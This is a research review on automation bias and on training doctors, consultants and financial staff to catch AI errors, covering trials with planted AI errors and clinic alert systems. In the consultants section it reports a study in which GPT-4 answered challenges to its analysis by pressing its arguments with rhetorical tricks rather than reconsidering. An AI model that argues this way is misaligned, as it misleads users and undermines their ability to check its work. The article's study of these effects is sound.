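Qazi's team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran both trials. For *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in *Nature Health*, they recruited 60 licensed physicians, all with training in AI. According to LUMS, the training took 20 hours and included how to recognise AI errors. Between December 2024 and May 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. Both groups could use conventional resources, and one could also use GPT-4o. Graders scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

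Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points (plausible range 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

This is a far larger gain than American doctors had shown. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Pakistani doctors' course, their lower scores without AI and their newer model could each explain a good part of the difference between the two gains. Without AI, they scored about 31 points lower than the Americans did, so they had much more room to improve. Poor prompting was one suggested reason for the American result, which would support crediting the course, but *Augmentation or erosion?*,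 a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that nobody had tested that explanation.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained doctors left much of its good advice unused. The physicians beat it in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed, which could help in deciding what a course should teach. Everyone in the trial had the training, so it cannot show that access to AI is not enough without training. LUMS reports that the study suggests this, and it may be true.

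### Trained doctors with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports a trial of how trained doctors respond to bad AI advice. The trial ran between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

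| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

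The two rows of the table are not independent evidence, because the overall score depended heavily on the top-choice diagnosis. Under the scoring rules in that entry, the best top choice earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis or good next step earned one. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), would have given the best top choice only two points.

The averages also understate how much each bad recommendation lowered scores. If the 14-point gap came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. If the others were unaffected, scores fell by about 40 points (28 / 0.7) among those who did. With a tool that errs in 10% of cases instead of half, a 28-point fall per error would lower the average score by 2.8 points, or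 by more if doctors catch fewer of the rarer errors.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) carefully states that AI-literacy training "did not eliminate automation bias". Because all the doctors in the trial were trained, it cannot show whether the training reduced that bias, or by how much. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points instead of 14, the training halved the harm. If they would also have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 8, it increased the harm, perhaps by making doctors more comfortable with the tool. The later trial of warning lights by Qazi and colleagues cannot answer the question either, because its 72 physicians were also all trained.

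To separate these possibilities, a trial would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each split between sound and flawed advice. The effect of the course would then be the difference between two gaps, which is harder to estimate than a single gap. The Lahore team calculated that 25 doctors per group would be enough to detect an 8-point gap. Detecting an 8-point reduction in the gap with the same reliability would take about 50 doctors per group, or 200 in all. A large hospital could run this trial without denying anyone the course by choosing at random who takes it first, testing everyone, and then training the rest.

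### Whether the advice had to come from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A colleague's confident mistake can mislead them too, but nobody would call that automation bias.

They are right about what the trial can establish. It had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so it does not show that doctors defer to a machine more than they would to a person. It also had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may come from not getting correct advice rather than from being misled. A doctor who ignored the flawed recommendation and then failed to solve the case alone would score lower than one who had received the right answer. Unaided doctors scored 42.6% in the earlier trial, but that figure cannot serve as the missing baseline because the two trials' scores do not seem comparable.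 Doctors with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other.

The objection that doctors might have believed the same error in a textbook should give a hospital little reassurance. The missed error harms patients either way, and a flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of doctors, while a colleague's mistake usually affects one or two. The objection does matter when choosing a course. If doctors trust AI more than other sources, teaching them how language models fail should help. If they are bad at testing any plausible claim they see before they have made up their minds, ordinary training in diagnosis might help more than more teaching about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that fluent AI text may plausibly be more persuasive, but that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

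### Medical students after a lecture

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI. In a practical exercise shortly afterwards, they ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 94 did not change in accuracy, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate, which is about 29% of those whose accuracy changed.

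The weakest students gained most, which is partly unavoidable, since a student who had already ranked the diagnoses correctly could not improve. No group skipped the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture limited how many students were harmed.

Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. Their main evidence is that students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did those who stayed the same. This evidence is weak because the question was how much the AI had influenced them, and a student who changed an answer because of the chatbot should report a strong influence whether the change was good or bad. The 26 students who got worse are better evidence, because they presumably would not have followed the advice if they had recognised it as bad.

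### Consultants with extra instruction in 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment with business users, run with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It compared people with and without instruction, but the instruction was about using the AI well, not about catching its errors. The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and concern the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now outdated.

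The 758 participants were working consultants, and their results could affect their bonuses. About a fifth had a first degree in economics or finance. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 plus a prompt engineering overview, with videos and documents showing effective ways to use the model.

About half of the consultants (373) had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders, which contained details that changed the right answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material. A credit analyst faces the same problem when a borrower's accounts look healthy but a remark from its finance director suggests otherwise.

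| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

If GPT-4 gave the wrong answer every time, the first-row values for the two groups that used it are equal to *s*, which is 0.71 without the overview and 0.60 with it. This difference is not significant by the usual standard (the *p*-values are between 0.08 and 0.10), so it is only weak evidence that the overview did harm. There is stronger evidence that consultants who had seen the overview finished sooner. One plausible explanation is that it made them more fluent with the tool without making them check more.

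The overview seems to have helped the other 385 consultants get more out of GPT-4. They developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, a task the model did well. Human graders gave them an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the overview. The gain from adding the overview was statistically significant. Because the overview was a lesson in prompting, its failure to protect consultants when the model was wrong is unsurprising, and the experiment does not show that a lesson in checking would fail too.

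The coherence result is the more worrying one for a firm that relies on managers to review junior staff's work. GPT-4 made the consultants' arguments more coherent even when their recommendation was wrong, so a manager who judges a memo by its coherence could easily approve the wrong brand.

Arguing with the model is not a dependable check either. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 BCG consultants, probably the same ones who used GPT-4 on the brand case, since the numbers match. When consultants challenged the model's analysis, it tended to intensify its arguments instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, who worked on both studies, as saying that this compromises the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture". That goes too far, because well over half of the consultants with GPT-4 still got the brand case right. But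 the finding is a good reason to teach people to check the spreadsheet and the interview notes instead of asking the model whether it is sure. Newer models may respond to challenges differently, and a firm can test its own tool for this in an afternoon.

### What a course would contain

General warnings are unlikely to be enough. Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk*, summarising an article in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, says that such warnings do not prevent automation bias and that trainees need practice in questioning AI output. The evidence suggests four components for a training course, but none of these trials compared working doctors or financial staff who received a given component with those who did not.

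**Practice on cases with planted errors.** *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with intentionally wrong advice, and that doctors pause to think whenever the AI's output conflicts with their bedside findings. Researchers have often used planted errors to measure reliance on AI, but that does not show that practising on them improves reliance.

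The exercises also need many cases in which the AI's advice is correct. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gave non-experts an art task in which the AI was misleading in five trials and correct in 19. Those who did better on the misleading trials tended to do worse on the correct ones (a correlation of −0.42), which suggests that some of them were rejecting advice whether or not it was right. A course that marked people only on the errors they caught would reward such indiscriminate rejection.

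Some professionals already reject too much correct AI advice. In the same study's dermatology task, misleading advice lowered professionals' accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. They kept a correct initial answer 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched from an incorrect one only 10% of the time when the AI was right. A course for this group should not teach more suspicion. It would be sensible to measure both rates before the course begins and set the mix of cases accordingly.

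Doctors should get feedback after each case, so that they find out at once if they have accepted a planted error or rejected good advice. The main argument for this is that experience without feedback teaches little, as the heart-sound experiment suggested. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* lowered an AI's quality partway through a task, and people's performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered. General wariness does not seem to be a substitute for feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students lost trust in an imperfect AI after seeing its output, but they still tended to follow its diagnoses. None of these studies tested whether case-by-case feedback works better.

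Of the training components, teaching users the failure patterns of their particular tool has been tested most directly, though not with clinicians or financial staff. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) used software to find the kinds of cases in which people should rely on an AI more or less, then taught users about them. On a task with driving images, where people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time, this raised accuracy by 5.4% compared with no onboarding. A simpler introduction without those patterns brought no significant gain, so familiarity with the task probably does not explain the result. The same method had no effect on accuracy on general-knowledge exam questions, where the AI was about 20 points better than the people. The researchers suspect that this gap, and the explanations the AI already gave, left little for the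 onboarding to add.

Each hospital would have to list the patterns in its own tool's errors. For a model that reads scans, *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* suggests teaching radiologists to recognise findings that the model has invented, a mistake human readers rarely make. For GPT-4o in the Pakistani trial, the list would have started with missed red flags. Such lists go out of date whenever the vendor updates the model, so someone would have to keep collecting errors, and this part of the course would need repeating.

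**Practice without the AI.** Professionals can correct a wrong answer only if they are able to find the right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, the least experienced radiologists were 79.7% accurate and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 45.5% respectively. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy.

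Practice without AI advice seems to build diagnostic skill. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* followed 1,066 students at five North American medical schools through 12,400 simulated cases. The students misdiagnosed about a fifth of the cases overall, and made fewer misdiagnoses as they practised. The study had no comparison group, and because it didn't involve AI advice, it is still unknown whether the skill carries over to catching an AI's mistakes.

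A course could combine the two by having trainees commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Talwalkar (2026) found that AI-written notes did little harm to medical students' own notes, possibly because the students had to form their own judgement first. But committing first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds, so it is probably more useful as diagnostic practice than as a safeguard.

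## Experiments with bankers, lenders and fraud analysts

Finance has far fewer controlled experiments than medicine, and most of them ask online volunteers to act as lenders or investors. The exceptions come from banks and lending companies that let researchers study their staff. Some of those studies also measure how clients fared financially after a professional reviewed the AI's advice, whereas few medical trials measure how patients fared after such a review.

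### Bankers with the final say

The most informative of these experiments used working professionals. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues recruited 27 experienced bankers at two branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was exploring whether to let customers invest in personal loans. In September 2021, each banker looked at ten past loans from an online lending platform, recommended whether a typical customer should invest in each, and rated the risk of default on a seven-level scale. The banker then saw an AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each one that was right.

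The AI was a neural network trained on about a million earlier loans, and it predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time. It used seven facts about each loan, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income. The bankers saw the same seven facts and never met a borrower, so they could add only their experience.

The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from about 8 points worse to about 2 points better. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say does not compromise the quality of the advice, but a safer conclusion is that they did not detect a loss.

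Despite the small gap in accuracy, the bankers' final recommendation differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Since the only options were to invest or not, one of the two was right each time they differed. To end up three points behind, the bankers must have corrected the AI in roughly 13.5 cases out of 100 and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in roughly 16.5. Their review therefore slightly reduced the number of loans that got good advice, but mainly changed which loans got it. Some of these disagreements may have been unintentional, because the bankers saw only the AI's risk rating and had to work out for themselves what it implied for an investor.

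### What customers did with the advice

In the second half of the experiment, the participants were real bank customers. Research assistants approached them in the branches in October and November 2021, and 130 remained in the final analysis. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided once before receiving advice and once after. Some customers, chosen by lottery, received the actual result of one of their decisions.

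The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from an AI and 42 that it came from a banker working with an AI. Another 43 received the same banker-and-AI advice, but the researchers told them only that it came from a banker.

Customers followed the joint advice 15.5 percentage points more often than the pure AI advice. The gap was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the gap for safer loans could be due to chance. Customers who received the joint advice also had payoffs about 45% higher, a gain that came from the riskier loans.

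These figures for the effect of involving a banker rest on only four of the ten loans, those on which both groups saw identical advice. The advice differed in some way on the other six, and because the analysis gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, those six can't contribute to the estimate. On the four loans, customers followed the joint advice 79.2% of the time and the AI's 68.3%. That is enough to suggest that people respond to a banker's involvement, but four loans are a weak basis for estimating how much richer it makes them.

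The 45% is also easy to misread because it compares the logarithms of payoffs, which give near-total losses a very heavy weight. Suppose a customer loses the whole €100 in a default. Preventing that loss in 8 of 100 decisions would appear as a gain of about 45%, although the average payoff would rise by only €8.

Customers who did not know about the AI followed the joint advice about as often as those who did, so a belief that a banker and an AI would be more accurate together does not seem to explain why customers followed it. Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 German-speaking volunteers, who all received the same advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. They conclude from this experiment that a banker's involvement works mainly by increasing emotional trust.

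A banker's name can therefore make advice more persuasive without making it better. This helped customers in the experiment, where both kinds of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn that it would hurt customers if the AI were unreliable. The bank had also given customers the recommendation that bankers made most often for each loan, but told them it came from a single banker. One banker's advice would probably have been less consistent.

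### Loan officers who know more than the model

Lenders may add more value when they have information that the AI lacks. In a 2020 field experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta studied working professionals who grant trade credit, which lets a business customer buy goods now and pay later. All of them received recommendations from an automated system, but the researchers gave half of them more freedom to depart from it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the lenders with more freedom lowered their credit risk by more on average, particularly with private clients that were not on social media. The software plausibly had the least information about those clients.

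Later research has been less favourable to human lenders. Chen and colleagues cite two studies, one of small-business loans (Liu, 2022) and one of car loans (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), in which a model outperformed people. Neither study tested people using the model's advice.

Chen and colleagues examined that combination among working loan officers, using company records rather than an experiment. The company lends to small businesses in China and let an AI make loan decisions alone from 2021 until mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers enough, and it rejected so many applicants that the company brought people back. An officer now reads the AI's report, talks to the applicant for about half an hour, and makes the final decision.

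For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officers' terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers' terms were more profitable in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so the comparison depends largely on how much the researchers assume the company would otherwise have earned with the money. The data also exclude every applicant the officers turned down.

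The finding about when the officers did well is more useful. Chen and colleagues report each effect as a share of the standard deviation, or typical variation, in what officers added or lost.

| Circumstance | Effect on the officer's contribution | After loan quality counted in evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer used information that is hard to quantify, such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit | +3.2% to +12.7% | Larger benefit |
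| Officer had personal ties to the people involved or was under pressure to meet targets | −9.3% to −15.5% | Smaller harm, except from lagging behind colleagues |
| Application was complex or from an unfamiliar industry | −10.0% to −20.5% | Larger harm |
| Officer was probably tired, for example just before dinner | −3.6% to −5.5% | Larger harm |

The last column reflects a change in July 2024, when the company began explicitly counting the default rate of an officer's recent loans in evaluations. Officers then seem to have used their own information better and done fewer favours, but they did worse when a case was complex or they were tired. Making people answer for quality may give them more to think about without increasing their capacity to think. The policy applied to all officers at once, so something else that changed that summer could also explain the pattern.

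### Explanations for fraud analysts and lay lenders

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three popular explanation methods with professional fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). The analysts reviewed online purchases with the help of a model, in conditions meant to match the real job. The researchers found no evidence that any of the methods added value. An earlier study of the same task in simpler conditions had reached very different conclusions.

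*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which lay people made simulated lending decisions and earned four cents for each correct one. They followed wrong AI recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% when an explanation showed which features mattered, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome for the loan. The predicted outcome comes from the same model as the recommendation, so it can be wrong for the same reasons, even though it may sound like extra evidence.

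### Pay and the choice not to know

All of these experiments showed people the explanation. At work, loan officers can often choose whether to open it, and that choice may depend on how they are paid. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with online volunteers. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that the 2,512 volunteers acted as loan officers for a private American lender.

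Each volunteer considered two unemployed people who each wanted to borrow $10,000. An AI estimated one borrower's chance of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. The volunteer could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. The loans were real, and the volunteers knew that the lender would act on their response if the researchers selected it. Some volunteers received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

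About 80% of the volunteers chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Tying the bonus to repayment, instead of fixing it, made people more likely to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the increase in people skipping the explanation at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies a rise from about 45% to about 54%.

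Volunteers on the repayment bonus avoided learning that the AI had rated someone as riskier for being female or not white, rather than extra reading in general. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, which the study's registration describes as whether their phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. When explanations revealed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, volunteers were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, and so to put the bonus at risk.

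The repayment bonus complicates the usual advice to give people a stake in the result. It held volunteers accountable for repayment but not for discrimination, and gave them a reason to avoid learning about the discrimination. When Chan let other participants reduce the earnings of volunteers who had been offered this bonus and had accepted biased recommendations, they took away an average of 13.3%. The penalties were 51% higher for volunteers who had chosen not to find out about the discrimination.

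A bank that wants bias to be noticed could send the explanations to a reviewer whose pay does not depend on repayment. This would probably work better than recording whether loan officers open the explanations, since an officer can open one without reading it. It is uncertain whether professionals would behave like Chan's volunteers. A loan officer has far more than a dollar at stake, but also faces discrimination law and an employer who can check the files.

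Pay can also make people more careful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) paid participants either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help, and the higher bonus reduced overreliance. Checking a maze could only help participants earn their bonus, whereas participants who opened the explanation in Chan's study could find a reason to give theirs up. Both results make sense if people look for information that helps them earn a bonus and avoid information that makes them uncomfortable about earning it.

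A second experiment by Chan showed that even people who want to be accurate can undervalue an explanation. An AI rated a past borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a full-time professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the rating was probably too harsh if the gap had caused it, but the certificate was no reason to doubt the rating otherwise.

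Participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. When Chan walked them through the reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%. A loan officer who has information the model lacks is in the same position, and a few minutes of instruction might show them why the explanation is worth opening. However, Chan measured what people would pay, and people who offer more may not use the explanation well.

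### Who feels responsible for the answer

Explanations might also weaken people's sense that the decision is theirs. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 online volunteers, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. After answering, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The verdict came with a SHAP explanation for 102 of the volunteers. The researchers had altered some of the data behind the verdicts so that the AI was right only half the time.

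On average, volunteers switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so the AI slightly reduced their accuracy. Those who felt they understood the AI's reasoning were more likely to trust it and to hold it responsible for the outcome. People with those attitudes switched from right answers to wrong ones more often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so encourage overreliance.

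The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The researchers decided at random who saw an explanation, but not who felt that the AI was transparent or responsible. Volunteers who saw explanations made about 0.3 more wrong switches each than those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance, as could the difference in how responsible the two groups held the AI. The volunteers also answered the questions about responsibility after the task. Someone who had just followed the AI several times had good reason to say that the outcome was partly its doing, so following the AI may have led people to hold it responsible.

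An experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University gives better evidence because the researchers varied who appeared to have done the work. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes how managers each had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex, depending on the group.

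BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports a study in which more than 1,200 managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. The share of accountability they assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points, while the AI's share rose by 8. The study tested managers in general, so applying its results to banks is an inference. But a bank could easily run the same test on its own credit reports, because changing a name on a screen costs almost nothing.

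### How investors treat forecasts made with AI

An analyst who uses AI also has to consider how clients will react. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 online volunteers in the United States who had investing experience. In the largest, 1,800 volunteers predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, then read a forecast of 5% and predicted again. The text attributed the forecast to analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI alone.

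Investors generally moved their expectations about halfway towards the forecast. An investor who started at the average of 8.3% would have gone down to about 6.6%. Investors moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI, and they rated forecasts as less credible when AI was involved. Those who knew more about AI were more willing to follow analysts who used it.

In the savings-bank experiment, customers followed an AI's advice more when a banker was added. That is consistent with this result, where advice became less persuasive when an AI was added to a person, because the two comparisons have different starting points. The bank's customers also followed the advice about five points less often when they knew the banker had used an AI, though that gap could be due to chance.

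The reactions had little to do with accuracy, since everyone read the same forecast. In another experiment, Stradi and Verdickt told some investors which statistical method the AI used. Investors moved further towards the forecast when the method was the simple and familiar ordinary least squares, but not when it was deep learning, which usually predicts returns better. If clients give good forecasts less weight because they mention AI, analysts have a commercial reason not to disclose that they use it, and clients then cannot ask how carefully anyone checked the work.

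The investors' caution may sometimes be wise. Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes a study in which more than 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and made less accurate forecasts than those who discussed the question with peers. The loss of accuracy is weak evidence because the study covered only one share over one month, and the same optimism could have been mistaken for skill if the price had jumped.

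None of these experiments gave working securities analysts AI drafts with planted errors, as the Lahore team did with doctors, so they can't show how often an analyst would catch a wrong revenue figure before it reached a client. A trial that did this would be easier to score than most medical ones, because the company's filings contain the right figures. It could also vary whose name goes on the note and whether the analyst's bonus depends on its accuracy, to test whether what Chan and Wiles found with other people holds for professionals.

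## Records of daily use and reports from users

Participants in an experiment usually see the AI's advice whether they want it or not, but people at work can skim it, dismiss it or never open the tool. The fullest record of such habits comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship.

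### A button that clinicians had to press

In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic medical record. A clinical officer who wanted a second opinion pressed a button to send the details of the visit to an OpenAI model, which returned written feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

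In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review the notes from 1,469 visits between July and September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the longest form of feedback. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response.

That is consistent with the ratings, because a clinician with a sound plan can approve of the feedback without changing the plan. The reviewers rated 77% of the original notes acceptable or better but had safety concerns about 37%, most often over an inappropriate drug or a serious diagnosis that the clinician had not considered. The AI's advice reduced the risk in only 118 visits, about a fifth of those that carried a risk.

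Clinicians were more likely to adopt harmful advice. The model made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians seem to have adopted them fully in 25 and partly in 42, or 58% of the total. Follow-up reviews found no patients who came to harm as a result. The difference may be partly due to how much work each change takes. Nearly half of the potentially harmful recommendations involved an inappropriate drug, which a clinician can add to a prescription in seconds, whereas a missed diagnosis may require another examination. A thumbs-up button could not have revealed either problem, since a clinician who accepts bad advice presumably approves of it.

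Staff told Obong'o and colleagues that they pressed the button mainly for challenging or unclear cases. This leaves out cases that look simple but are not, because someone who thinks a visit is routine has no reason to ask for a second opinion. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that turned out to be a heart defect. Njeri credits a later version of AI Consult, which checks every visit, and says the child "would have just gone home" on any other day.

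### Alerts that interrupt

The later version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on to the next. A green tick means the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can read or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

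*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda worked out several details of this design by trial and error. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Red alerts for incomplete patient histories appeared so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert set off a new check of half-written notes, which produced another red alert.

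From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. These clinicians saw about half of the study's nearly 40,000 patients. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

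In the first few weeks, clinicians with the tool finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as those who never saw the alerts. In March, Penda began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limitations, and staff discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it.

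| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began | Visits with an error after coaching began, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | about 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | about 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | about 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | about 57% and 49% |

(The last column follows from the reductions and from the number of visits it took to avoid one error.)

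It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the coaching, because other things changed at about the same time. During the first month, Penda's engineers found that the system slowed badly when many clinicians used it at once, and they rebuilt it to reply in under three seconds on average. They also rewrote some of the model's instructions. Red alerts had not always been visible. An infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in that period. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda coached everyone who had the tool, so no group used a fast, reliable tool without coaching for comparison. The plausible ranges for the two periods also overlap, so chance could account for some of the improvement in diagnosis and treatment.

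Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts carries its own risk because it rewards them for clearing alerts, whether they improve the treatment, describe the same treatment more fully, or follow an alert that is wrong. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left almost no red alerts unresolved, which is a good result only if red alerts are almost always right.

Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red, 54% on yellow and 34% on green. An error was therefore less likely after a green tick, but clinicians still needed to check. These percentages are rough, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

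A larger uncertainty is whether the tool improved patients' care or only clinicians' notes. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. The biggest improvement was in history-taking, where a reader of the notes can't tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or didn't record the answer. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

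Visits also took longer with the tool, lasting a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. At that rate, clinicians spent very roughly 47 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided (3.4 extra minutes × 13.9 visits), although the tool also prevented other errors in that time. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, helped write it and selected the physicians who rated the notes.

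### The trial of patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a trial that began four days after that study ended and had a different funder, the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without almost the same tool and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

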